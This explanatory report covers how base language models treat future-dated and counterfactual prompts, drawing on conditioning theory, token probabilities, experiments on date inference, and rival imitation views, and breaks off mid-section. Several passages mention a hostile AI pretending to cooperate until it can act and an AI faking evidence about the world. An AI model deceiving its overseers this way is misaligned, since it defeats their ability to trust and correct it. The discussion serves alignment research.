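# How base language models respond to future-dated and counterfactual prompts

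## Base models, prompts and what the experiments test

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. It gets no further training in answering questions or following instructions. People use it by supplying the start of a document, called the prompt, and letting the model write the rest.

The start of that document need not be true. A user can head a page with a date in 2050 or the name of a journal that doesn't exist, or put a famous mathematician's name above a student's exercise. Some researchers have hoped that such prompts would make a model produce better work, perhaps even a preview of later research. The responses are also evidence about what a base model does when it predicts text. According to conditioning theory, the model infers what situation probably produced the prompt and continues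 the text from there. Rival accounts hold that it does much less than this.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Numbers are often split into several tokens. For example, OLMo2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, handles "2002" as "200" followed by "2". Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then samples one token (draws it at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the prompt and runs the network again. Two runs from the same prompt therefore usually differ, and one unlikely draw near the start can greatly change the rest of the text, because every later prediction depends on it.

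Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At temperature 1, the program draws them at those rates. At 0.5, the rates become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the top candidate, so the same prompt gives the same text every time unless small numerical differences in the computation change which token ranks first.

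The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes tiny. Researchers therefore mostly use log-probabilities, which can be added instead of multiplied. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Small differences per token can add up to large ones over a page. If a new heading raises the log-probability of each token in a twenty-token sentence by 0.1 nats, the sentence gains 2 nats, which makes it e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

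The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. It is December 2023 for OLMo2 and September 2020 for the older Pythia models. A future-dated prompt is presented as written on a date after the cutoff. The training data contain no text written on that date, but they may contain plenty about it, such as science fiction, budget projections and climate scenarios. Much of the difficulty in interpreting future-dated prompts comes from this difference.

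### Base models and tuned models

Almost nobody uses a base model in daily life. The assistants that people talk to are tuned models, which are base models with further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first continue the next-token training on text made up only of questions and good answers, which teaches the format. Then they collect human comparisons of paired responses, train a second model to predict which response people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that score well. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

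One of Lambert's examples shows the difference between base and tuned models. The prompt is an unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moves on to John McCain, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model of the same size, writes only two sentences, giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Both get the president right, but only the tuned model responds as if the fragment were a question. The base model produces the kind of loosely connected page where such a fragment might well appear, which is not a mistake by the standard of its training.

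### Three kinds of prompt

The first of the three kinds of prompt includes a claim about the date. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider asking a model what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in 2050. In practice, this means writing the top of a page from the site, with the site's name and a 2050 date, and letting the model fill in the post.

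Dated prompts are older than ChatGPT, and *CTRL* (2019) contains an early example with dates in the past. CTRL's developers trained the language model on web pages with their addresses attached. The prompt was a CNN web address containing a date and a few words about a US president meeting a British prime minister. With a date in September 2007, the model wrote a report of George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair. With the year changed to 2014, it wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron and included the "Story highlights" label of a CNN page, so the date affected the layout as well as the names. Bush and Blair fit the period, but Blair had left office in June 2007, three months before the date in the address.

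A second kind of prompt makes a claim about the venue, which may be prestigious, invented or partly both. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, a tuned model from OpenAI, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model's continuation began with a statement that, unfortunately, no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same title, attributing the invented report to the real Alignment Research Center, the model produced an introduction stating that the report presents a full solution.

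The third kind makes a false claim about the author. For example, a prompt might put "Solution by Terence Tao" above an ordinary analysis exercise that Tao, a leading mathematician, had nothing to do with. Prompts that give a false venue or byline are called counterfactual prompts.

All three need a comparison. Replacing Tao's name with an unknown person's is a better control than deleting the line with the claim, because deleting the line also changes the prompt's length and format, and either change could alter the response by itself.

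### Three ways of measuring the response

The simplest method is to read what the model writes. Samples show details that no score would capture, such as whether a page headed 2050 reads as a news report or a short story, or whether "today" in it refers to 2050 or to the time of training. But each sample is a single draw, and somebody chose which ones to print. Hubinger and colleagues state that they printed their first attempt each time, which addresses the selection problem but still leaves one sample per prompt. They also acknowledge that an article claiming to solve a problem may not be the model's best attempt at solving it. Impressive pairs of samples are easy to find but hard to interpret. An earlier draft of their paper added a future date to the title where the published version has the ARC label, and they removed that example when further tests made them doubt that the effect was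 real.

When a task has a known answer, researchers can score the model's response. The natural way to test whether a distinguished byline raises quality is to give the model a few hundred problems with and without the byline and compare the number of correct answers. Lambert distinguishes two scoring methods. In one, the program samples an answer and checks whether it matches the correct one. In the other, log-likelihood scoring, the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and marks the item correct if the correct answer has the highest probability. Evaluators of base models favour log-likelihood scoring because it does not require the model to produce an answer in a particular form.

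Scores show how large an effect is, but they are noisy. Lambert cites work on the Olmo 3 models in which most evaluations varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points under the same set-up. Those models were tuned, and base models may vary more or less, but a one-point gain from adding a famous byline is probably not evidence of an effect. Even a real gain would have more than one possible explanation, since the name might have changed what the model infers about the writer or only made textbook vocabulary more likely. Responses to future-dated prompts often can't be scored at all, because nobody can grade a paper dated 2050.

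The remaining method measures the probabilities of particular next tokens instead of having the model generate text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used the fragment "In [year] there", filling in each year from 1950 to 2050. An English writer today would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2045 there" with "will". The researchers compared the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will", and looked for the year at which the second group becomes more probable than the first. In each of the 13 base models they tested, the five words together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average across those years.

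Reading a model's probabilities directly avoids sampling noise and registers shifts too small to appear in a handful of samples. It also uses the model only for what it was built to do, which is predict the next token. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with putting the question in words. For example, one can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", or quote the fragment and ask which word is most likely to come next. The two methods often disagreed, and more so the further the question departed from plain continuation. Direct readings generally did as well as the questions or better. Hu and Levy conclude that a failed answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. At least five of their six models were tuned, which should have made them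 better than base models at answering questions.

Next-token probabilities cannot describe a whole document. They cover only the words the researcher thought to check, at one position, and concluding from a change of tense that the model is writing from a particular year is an interpretation. Researchers also need access to the probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the ability to get log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models. Much of the work on closed models has to rely on samples and scores.

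### Why base models are hard to test

The first problem is that a base model may continue the text of a question instead of answering it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often when the prompt contained only the question. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the researchers formatted the question as a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which an answer comes next.

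Even when a base model answers, its answers can vary widely. van Adrichem and colleagues tried ten prompts for the current year, such as "Story: The year is". The smaller OLMo2 base model gave years averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and assigned only about 6% probability to the year it produced. After instruction tuning, it gave 2023 every time. Yet the base model's verb tenses also shifted at 2023. This illustrates Hu and Levy's warning, because anyone who had only prompted the base model for the year would have concluded that it had no information about the current year.

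Wording and layout affect base models' results enough to complicate all of these experiments. Lambert notes that formatting alone can take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on the same five mathematics benchmarks in several layouts. It averaged 38.2 with the question alone, 26.5 in the format of Qwen's own chat models, 23.8 with four worked examples before the question, and 0.0 in the conversational layout that had helped the DeepSeek models. Differences that large could hide a real effect of a prestigious journal name, and a side effect of layout could be mistaken for one.

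Lowering the temperature does not help much. Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their prompts on the original davinci, the base version of GPT-3, and found it hard to get sensible text at temperature zero, where the model tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages. At higher temperatures the output varies more, so the experimenter needs many samples to distinguish an effect of the prompt from random variation. Tuned models produce sensible text more reliably, which helps explain why so many published examples come from them.

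It is also unclear what counts as a base model. The Qwen result above is odd because a model that has only learned to continue web pages should not do best on bare questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text. This practice seems to be common. In announcing *Trinity Large*, a 400-billion-parameter model, Arcee AI wrote that "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in". It also released TrueBase, an earlier checkpoint of the same model without any such data, for researchers who want to study the effects of pretraining alone. For most other models, the label "base" is a matter of degree, and outsiders often cannot check how well it fits.

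### Why results from tuned models need a label

Tuning changes the spread of continuations that a prompt allows, which is what these experiments measure. According to *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), tuning typically cuts the effective number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a response the number can fall from about 12 to 1.2. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous researcher janus reports that the tuned model text-davinci-002, when asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, repeatedly gave nearly the same reply, often with more than 99% probability on each successive token. The base model davinci spread its probability over many different replies.

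Results from a tuned model can mislead about the base model in either direction. The tuned model may ignore a false byline because its training rewarded one good style of answer whatever the heading, while the base model would have responded to the name. The tuned model may also respond to the heading for the wrong reason. When text-davinci-003 generated an announcement of a full solution under the ARC heading, it may have inferred something about ARC's reports, or it may have treated the longer title as a firmer request. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that tuning complicates the interpretation. They think it plausible that many tuned models still work as predictors of text, though they are less sure of this for models trained on human feedback. If they are right, results from tuned models are some evidence about base models, but it is hard to say how much without running the same test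 on both.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a base model. OpenAI's *davinci-002* is a base model with no training in following instructions, but *text-davinci-002* is a tuned model. *Davinci-002* later replaced the original *davinci* and has a training cutoff of September 2021.

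## The case that models infer the situation behind a prompt

Conditioning theory treats a prompt as evidence about where a text came from. If the theory is right, a model that continues a web page well has estimated who wrote the page, when, and for which readers, and its continuation depends on those estimates. Hubinger and colleagues state the theory most fully, building on several blog posts from 2022. They asked whether people could safely get useful research from a predictive model by choosing the right prompt, which depends on whose writing the model would be predicting. They wrote mainly about models more powerful than those of early 2023, but thought the theory plausibly described the early 2023 models too.

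### The training data as a camera

The central example comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and colleagues, in which a model predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage may look the same as if the diamond were still there. Although the model predicts only the footage, it needs some representation of the vault, the thief and the camera to predict well, including things that never appear in the footage, because any of them could affect what the camera shows later.

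For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data. Things happen, people write about some of them, some of that writing reaches the web, a scraper collects some of the pages, filters discard many of those, and a program cuts the rest into tokens. The model receives only the tokens. Hubinger and colleagues call the aspects of the world further back in this chain "hidden states". These include a page's author, the events that prompted it, and the date it was written. Unlike frames from a real camera, pages in the training data aren't necessarily in chronological order, so the model has to estimate when each was written.

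Training on text may lead a model to infer the situation behind a prompt because what people write depends on their surroundings. Knowing a football reporter's style doesn't help much in predicting the next sentence of a match report without knowing what happened in the match. Hubinger and colleagues therefore reject, at least for capable models, the view that a model imitates one author at a time and represents nothing else. They don't expect it to simulate the whole world in detail either, because extra detail improves predictions less and less. A model would probably represent the writer's immediate circumstances fairly closely and distant events only roughly. This argument concerns what very good prediction requires, so it is less persuasive for small or weak models.

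### Inference back, prediction forward

On this account, a prompt is an observation through the camera. The model infers which hidden states would most probably have produced it, then predicts what else the camera would show if those states were real. Information from late in a story can change the inferred beginning. If somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. Likewise, a prompt might show a researcher starting a project and then the top of a report dated a year later. To write the report, the model has to fill in what the researcher did during that year.

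The situation a model infers from a prompt depends on what it has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has learned little about Hubinger might infer that he wanted to be near family. If a model has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation fits poorly, and the model might infer an earthquake instead. The same prompt can therefore have different effects on two models, even if both behave exactly as the theory predicts.

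The theory doesn't require the model to carry out these steps literally. A reader of the forum version of the paper by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues objected that inference back to hidden states seemed an extremely strong assumption. One author replied that this inference and the network of hidden states were "just conceptual handles" for thinking about how a predictor might work. So the theory is best read as a claim about behaviour, which researchers can test from outputs alone: the model's probabilities are roughly what they would be if it had made the inference.

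### Why a prompt can't establish a fact

A user can give the model a text saying that Terence Tao wrote a solution, but can't make that true for the model, which has to estimate how the line came to be there. Tao may have written the page, a student may have copied out his notes, or somebody may have added his name as a joke. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of input an "observation conditional". They contrast it with conditioning on a fact about the world itself, such as whether a diamond is in a vault.

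Better evidence narrows the possibilities but doesn't reduce them to one. The words "New York Times" at the top of an article are weak evidence that the newspaper published it, since anybody can type them. If every training document carried its true web address, an address at nytimes.com would be much stronger evidence, but somebody could still have faked or mislabelled it.

Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, considers a prompt in which a speaker called Alice claims to be the world's best alignment researcher and then answers questions. The text could come from an able and honest researcher, an overconfident human who happens to do well on the test questions, or a hostile AI pretending to cooperate until it can act. To make the overconfident human less probable, Jermyn suggests adding Alice's correct proofs of 132 theorems to the prompt. Proofs are harder to fake than a boast,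 so they are stronger evidence of mathematical ability. They are evidence of skill at alignment research only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated, and they don't help rule out the hostile AI, which could also have written them.

### The formula

In symbols, the theory says:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(continuation | origin, prompt) × P(origin | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every origin the model treats as possible. The model averages its predictions of what comes next under each origin, weighting each prediction by the probability of that origin given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to how common the origin is in general, multiplied by how often it would produce this particular prompt.

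Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page headed "Solution by Terence Tao" has a 20% chance of coming from Tao and an 80% chance of coming from a student, and that Tao's solutions are correct 95% of the time and the student's 60%. The model's continuation should be correct with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 67%. The byline helps, but by much less than the 35-point difference between Tao and the student.

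The weights on possible authors also change while the model writes, because each sampled token becomes part of the prompt. A mistake sampled by chance early on can therefore outweigh a prestigious heading. Suppose the first few lines contain a type of slip found in 1% of Tao's solutions and 20% of students'. The probability that Tao is the author then falls from 20% to about 1%, and the model should go on to write the rest of a student's solution.

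The sum matters because a short text could usually have come from more than one source. The *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to janus's writings on language models, notes that a model usually lacks the information to identify which process produced the text it is given.

Xie, Liang and colleagues published a mathematical version of the theory before the paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Their 2021 paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same formula, with a hidden "concept" in place of the origin, to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Nobody trained it for this task, and such lists look little like ordinary prose. They propose that models learn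 to do this because sentences within a training document share a theme. In a short biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name, so a model that predicts biographies well must detect the pattern and continue it.

Xie and colleagues proved a result for an idealised case. Each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each one. The document's concept sets the probabilities of the moves. They assumed that the language model had learned the training distribution exactly. Each example in the prompt then multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept, as long as it provides more information about the concept than the prompt's unusual format destroys. With enough examples, the right concept has nearly all the probability, and the model gives the best available answer. They also trained small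 networks only to predict tokens in artificial documents of this kind. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and by varying the data they found that the hidden concepts were crucial to the effect.

This is good evidence that next-token training can produce inference about hidden causes, at least where researchers built those causes into the data. It is weaker support for the more ambitious uses of conditioning theory, because the proof assumes that the right concept is among those that generated the training documents. The writer of a short biography meets that condition, but a forum post really written in 2050 does not.

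### A real future or a counterfactual present

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which a model that follows the theory could treat a page with the layout of the Alignment Forum and a date in 2050. The model might predict a real future, which would require inferring a plausible course of events from the training cutoff to 2050 and writing what researchers would have written by then. Or it might predict a counterfactual present, an imagined version of the time of training in which this page somehow exists. Only the first kind of prediction would give anything like a forecast.

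Whether a model can treat a prompt dated 2050 as genuine depends on how it has generalised from its training data. If it has learned to predict whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, it gives a genuine 2050 post a probability of zero, and by Bayes' rule no further evidence can raise that probability. If it has instead learned, for example, to predict what a scraper like the one that collected its training data would find at any time, it can still treat the post as possibly genuine.

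A model has never seen text from after its training cutoff, so it has little reason to expect any. It might well treat a full solution to AI alignment as more likely to have somehow appeared in the present than to have reached its training data from the future. But the training data contain pages from many different years, so a somewhat later page wouldn't be so strange. The model must also be uncertain about exactly when data collection stopped, and developers sometimes train a model on 2021 data and then continue with data from 2022. These reasons to expect later pages seem much stronger for a date a few months after the cutoff than for 2050.

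To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose a model treats a genuine 2050 post as 10,000 times less probable than a present-day story or joke dated 2050. Both carry the date, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Suppose the prompt also copies the site's layout exactly, which 90% of genuine posts would do but only 1% of the stories and jokes. This is strong evidence, and it multiplies the odds of a genuine post by 90, but the probability of one is still just under 1%.

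Hubinger and colleagues' best guess is that the models of 2023 mostly predicted counterfactual presents. The guess rests partly on informal tests of tuned GPT-3.5 models, and they think direct evidence would be hard to get without tools for examining a model's internal workings.

They also think developers could train models to predict the real future. One way is to present the training data in order of date, so that the model is always predicting text later than anything it has seen. But nearly all of this practice would be over very short intervals, and skill at predicting the next day may not carry over to the next decade. Another way is to label every document with its true date and web address, as CTRL's developers did with addresses. A 2050 date in the label would then be far more credible than one in the text, because a story set in 2050 would be labeled with the date it was actually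 published. If conditioning theory is right, a model trained this way should respond quite differently to a future date in the label than to the same date in the text.

### Dates and expertise

The main prediction about dates is that changing the year in a prompt affects the whole text. If the model infers that the text was written in that year, the tense, office-holders, prices, technology and meaning of "today" should all fit the year, including details the prompt never mentioned. If it instead infers that a page headed 2050 is a short story, it should produce a good story about 2050 of the kind a present-day author would write, and the future in it will be one that people had imagined before the cutoff.

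To predict text from a real future, a model also has to account for what changed in the intervening years. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, one of the 2022 posts, describes a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits the Earth. A powerful enough model would account for how society had changed by then. It would also account for when the broadcast took place, since communications might fail some time before the impact. A model predicting a counterfactual present could add the asteroid and leave nearly everything else as it was at the cutoff.

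The theory predicts better work when the prompt contains credible signs of a better author, and little or no improvement from signs that anybody could have added. So 132 correct proofs should improve Alice's work more than the words "world's best". The same 2022 post, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, stresses that prompts select for what is likely rather than what is best. In its example, a request for a lot of paperclips should produce a person buying them at a shop, because that is the most common way to get a lot of paperclips. By the same reasoning, a title that promises a brilliant paper should produce the kind of paper that usually has such a title.

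The improvement is also limited, since a prompt cannot give a model abilities it lacks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of prompts with less and less probable claims and measuring performance until it stops improving. They meant this as a safety precaution, but it would also be a good test of the theory. Performance should rise while the claims are credible and then level off. It might even fall once the claims are so implausible that the model infers the text is a joke.

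### Improbable claims

An extraordinary claim can appear in a text for many reasons other than being true. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a post titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke. The less likely the serious book is, the more likely the joke becomes, since a joke doesn't require anything unusual to have happened in the world. The same applies to fiction, because a story can contain any claim. A model that predicts counterfactual presents should be especially prone to write fiction in response to a 2050 date, because hardly anyone today puts that date on a page for any other reason.

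The text might also be a prompt. Collections of prompts exist on the web, and a model that infers the text came from one might add further instructions instead of carrying out the ones given. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the user could hide the fact that the text is a prompt, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, anyone can check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them together, but finding them may be beyond everyone alive. Similarly, a capable model might notice that a page supposedly from the future contained only things that people in the present could have made up.

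Several independent reports of the textbook, on days other than April 1st and with technical reviews, would make a joke less probable. But each added detail can be wrong, and Jermyn recommends leaving out whatever isn't needed, since the model will fill the gaps with the most probable details it can. The model may also infer a different world in which a strange claim is more plausible. Given an unusually good piece of alignment research dated today, for example, it could infer a present in which the whole field is further ahead.

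Claims that contradict the training data raise a further problem. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), Jermyn's follow-up post, considers a prompt describing a past in which the industrial revolution never took place. A model might still mention aeroplanes later in the text, because they are so common in the training data. The theory requires the model to carry the claim through to its consequences, and in this case it would have failed to do so.

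Hubinger and colleagues propose an experiment on the same question, in which a model continues an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook after the number of spatial dimensions has been changed to seven. The model might continue with science fiction, ignore the change and reproduce the original textbook, or work out the correct physics for seven dimensions. Conditioning theory could accommodate all three, so the experiment would not be a decisive test. Science fiction is a reasonable continuation if the page comes from a novel, and the unchanged textbook is reasonable if the "seven" is a misprint. For almost any continuation, one can find an origin that would explain it after the fact. The theory makes a definite prediction only when one origin has to explain several features of the text together. For example, it would count against the theory if the model used seven dimensions in one equation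 and three in the next, with no sign that the author was confused.

### When quality points to an AI

According to the theory, a model should assign a higher probability to an AI author when the work is better than humans usually produce. Suppose AI systems write 1% of the articles in a collection, and 1 in 100 of their articles is top quality, compared with 1 in 10,000 human articles. A million articles would then include 100 top-quality ones by AI and 99 by humans. Given a top-quality article, a model that has learned these rates should raise its probability of an AI author from 1% to about 50% (100 out of 199).

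The result depends on the share of articles that AI systems write and on how much more often AI systems reach the top level of quality than people do. If AI systems wrote 10% of articles and nothing else changed, the probability that an AI system wrote a top-quality article would be about 92%. If AI systems and people reached the top level equally often, quality would not be evidence of who wrote the article, and the probability would stay at 1%. Text doesn't have to be high quality to suggest an AI author. GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence and then described the text as a language model's output, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, presumably because its training data included discussions of an earlier model that did the same.

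Hubinger and colleagues use chess to illustrate how the date affects inferences about who produced something. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 most likely came from exceptional human players, but a game with the same moves in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. Models with different training cutoffs should differ in a similar way. Given the same excellent essay without a date, OLMo2 should assign a higher probability to an AI author than Pythia does, because Pythia's training data end more than three years earlier.

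This is a serious complication for anyone hoping to get advanced research from a future-dated prompt. A date in 2050 makes a great advance more believable, since people have had longer to work on it, but it also makes it more probable that an AI did the work. An early date makes the advance harder to believe because people have had less time. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* considers a prompt in which somebody appears to solve alignment perfectly within a year, and argues that such sudden success would itself suggest the work of an AI, possibly a deceptive one. Hubinger and colleagues add that a prompt can make AI authorship less probable by describing a world with few AI systems, for instance after a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories. This works only if the disaster is more believable than the possibility that a powerful AI already exists and has faked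 the evidence. For work beyond what any group of humans could produce, they expect the model to predict an AI author regardless of what else is in the prompt.

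## The case that models imitate present-day text or follow surface cues

A model could continue a page dated 2050 without inferring much about where the page came from. On the present-day imitation view, it continues the page as a writer from before the training cutoff would, usually as fiction or speculation. On the surface association view, the date makes some nearby words more probable and others less so, and the model does not form a single account of the text's origin. Both views imply that the continuation would not be a real preview of 2050, but they predict different kinds of failure.

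### The argument from the training data

The case for present-day imitation comes largely from online debates about whether a language model could write the safety research of later decades. Critics of the plan wanted what a researcher in 2050 would actually write. They expected to get what somebody today imagines that researcher writing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model to give higher probability to the documents in its training data.
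2. All of those documents date from before the cutoff, including every one headed 2050.
3. Whatever followed a 2050 heading in training was therefore the work of somebody who didn't know what 2050 would be like, such as a novelist or a pension planner.
4. The continuation that scores best in training is the one such a writer would produce.
5. A user's prompt headed 2050 resembles those documents, so the model continues it in the same way.

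The first four steps are hard to dispute. The fifth is a guess about how the model generalises, because training tests its predictions only on documents in the training data. Those documents probably did not include a page dated 2050 in the exact layout of the Alignment Forum, so the model had no example of how such a page should continue.

One reason to accept the fifth step is that training gives a model little practice at predicting text from the future. To write what someone would actually post in 2050, the model would have to work out how science and politics develop in the decades after its training cutoff, and no training document tests its ability to do that.

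Training also only weakly penalises a model for treating a future-dated document as genuine. Suppose a model gives half its probability to a real post from 2050 and half to a story. When the text is a story, the model's total loss is at most one bit higher than that of a model that was certain of the story, because halving a probability adds one bit. If a 1,000-token story takes 3 bits per token to predict, the extra bit adds about one part in 3,000 to the loss. A penalty this small can still shape a model if it recurs across many documents, but the outcome probably depends a great deal on how the network happens to generalise.

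A model trained on old text gives some idea of what imitation might look like. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training data end in 1930. Asked about 2026, talkie predicted a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railroads, with steamships that take ten days from London to New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in under a week, so at least on this point talkie wasn't extending the trends of its time and seems to have drawn on older visions of the future. A model that imitates "present-day" text may therefore be imitating people who wrote long before its cutoff. The example is only suggestive, since talkie was answering a question, probably in a version tuned to do so, rather than continuing a page dated 2026.

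### When a future date should produce fiction

If models imitate present-day text, they should write fiction more often as the date in the prompt moves further into the future, but not for every future date. Magazines print next month's date on the cover, conferences publish programmes for the following summer, and people mistype years, so a date shortly after the cutoff has many ordinary, factual precedents. A date in 2050 has far fewer precedents, and these include population tables and climate scenarios as well as novels. A heading such as "Projected emissions, 2050" should therefore produce a projection.

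Telling fiction from a forecast is also harder than it looks, because a model can base either one only on text written before its cutoff. They differ in that a novelist chooses details to make a good plot rather than because they are likely. A model that writes fiction should therefore produce more coups and scientific breakthroughs than are likely to happen, even when its prose reads like a news report.

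Some people suggested adding invented newspapers from the future to the training data to expose the model to later dates. Critics answered that a capable model would recognise the newspapers as present-day inventions. The web already contains a lot of fiction set in the future, and a little more would probably change nothing.

### The case for extrapolation

The argument's second premise is open to the objection that a model can't determine exactly when data collection ended, but this uncertainty matters little for a prompt dated 2050.

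The better reply is that a model's response to a future date may depend on the kind of text the date appears in. A long-running forum has posts from many different years, so a model can learn how their subjects and jargon change over time. It might continue those trends when given a forum heading with a later date, because forum posts are expected to be factual. The same date on the first page of a novel doesn't give the model that reason to extrapolate.

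Text contains trends that a model can use to predict later text. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* defined the task of predicting a later period's text from earlier documents, and its models did better than strong baselines that ignored time. But Li and Flanigan built those models for this purpose, whereas an ordinary base model sees a date only where a page happens to include one. Their result suggests that base models could extrapolate, but it doesn't show that any of them do.

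A factual venue and a future date also give conflicting evidence about whether a text is factual, and the training data may not show how to resolve the conflict. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, a post about making language models into better statistical tools, raises the general problem that knowing how a text depends on each of two labels separately isn't enough to determine how it depends on both together. Suppose a model has learned that nearly all pages in a newspaper's layout are factual and that most pages headed 2030 are not. A newspaper page headed 2030 could then lead to a sober extrapolation or to a short story laid out as news, since both are consistent with everything in the training data.

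Like Hubinger and colleagues, the post's author recommends labelling training documents with their dates. The author thinks this would make genuine extrapolation more likely but concedes that "The LLM could still be drawing on sci-fi", since no training document would be labelled 2030. The author adds that a tuned chatbot could instead be producing text optimised to sound helpful and plausible.

Counterfactual prompts face a further difficulty if they describe a different world. A model can learn how writing changes from year to year because its training data vary in date, but all of the data come from one world. The model therefore has no examples of writing from a world that has permanently avoided dangerous AI. Defenders of such prompts pointed out that novels and mistaken histories describe other worlds all the time. Their opponents replied that the people who wrote those books live in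 this world. That reply seems right, since a novel is evidence of how people here imagine another world.

An invented journal is a much milder case. New journals appear every year, so the training data contain many ordinary papers under unfamiliar journal names.

### Overlap with the counterfactual present

In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought that models given a future date tended to predict "an article from the internet now but claiming to be from the future". That description also fits the view that models imitate present-day text. For a bare 2050 heading, this view and the view that models infer a page's origin lead to the same expected output. They may even share an explanation, because "a novelist writing in 2023" is one possible origin that the model may have inferred.

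The two hypotheses predict different behavior when the prompt contains strong evidence of something unusual. Suppose a page dated 2050 opens with a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved by the training cutoff. A model that predicts a counterfactual present should continue at that standard, because the proof is evidence that some person or AI in that world can do such work. A model that imitates typical writers should soon fall back to the level of the mathematics in its training data.

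Training a model with trusted date labels would provide another test. If the model strictly imitates its training text, it has no text labeled 2050 to copy, so when given that label it should probably write much as it does for the latest labels it saw, rather than treat the label as a sign that the text really comes from 2050.

### A collection of word associations

A model can look as if it understands dates just by learning which words tend to appear with them. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that simple counts of which verb tenses appear with which years closely match the tenses the OLMo2 base models use. A 2050 heading might likewise make "fusion" and "colony" more probable, because those words often appear near such dates, while the president's name and the price of coffee remain those of the present day.

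Training could easily produce a model that follows surface cues. Training scores each token separately, so a rule that helps on many pages persists even if it occasionally conflicts with another rule. Ordinary documents are consistent, so a model that picks up cues from nearby words will usually produce consistent text too. The conflicts appear when a prompt combines things that don't normally go together, as prompts with a false byline or a future date do.

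*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* expects language models to be "a big bag of heuristics, one way or another", even with carefully labelled training data. Hubinger and colleagues also list a loose collection of heuristics among the things a language model might be. They add that any such account has to explain induction heads, mechanisms inside the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction heads work even on sequences that weren't in the training data, so a model can't be just a table of memorised phrases. But copying is still a fairly shallow operation. If "2050" keeps appearing in the generated text, the model may only be copying it from the heading.

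*Against LLM Reductionism* rejects descriptions of language models as pattern matchers or "stochastic parrots", but explains that models that learn only shallow patterns should do badly on data unlike their training data. A page from 2050 is clearly such data, so future-dated prompts ought to be a hard test for people who think models do more than associate surface features.

CTRL generated text in which Bush met Blair three months after Blair had left office. If the model was following surface cues, it may have put the two men together because their names appeared together in years of news. But a model that had inferred the date correctly and hadn't learned when Blair resigned could make the same mistake.

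### When two measures disagree

If a model has one belief about when a text was written, different ways of measuring that belief should agree. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* describes a check based on Bayes' rule. A researcher has the model write a text for a given date, then removes the date and has the model infer it from the text.

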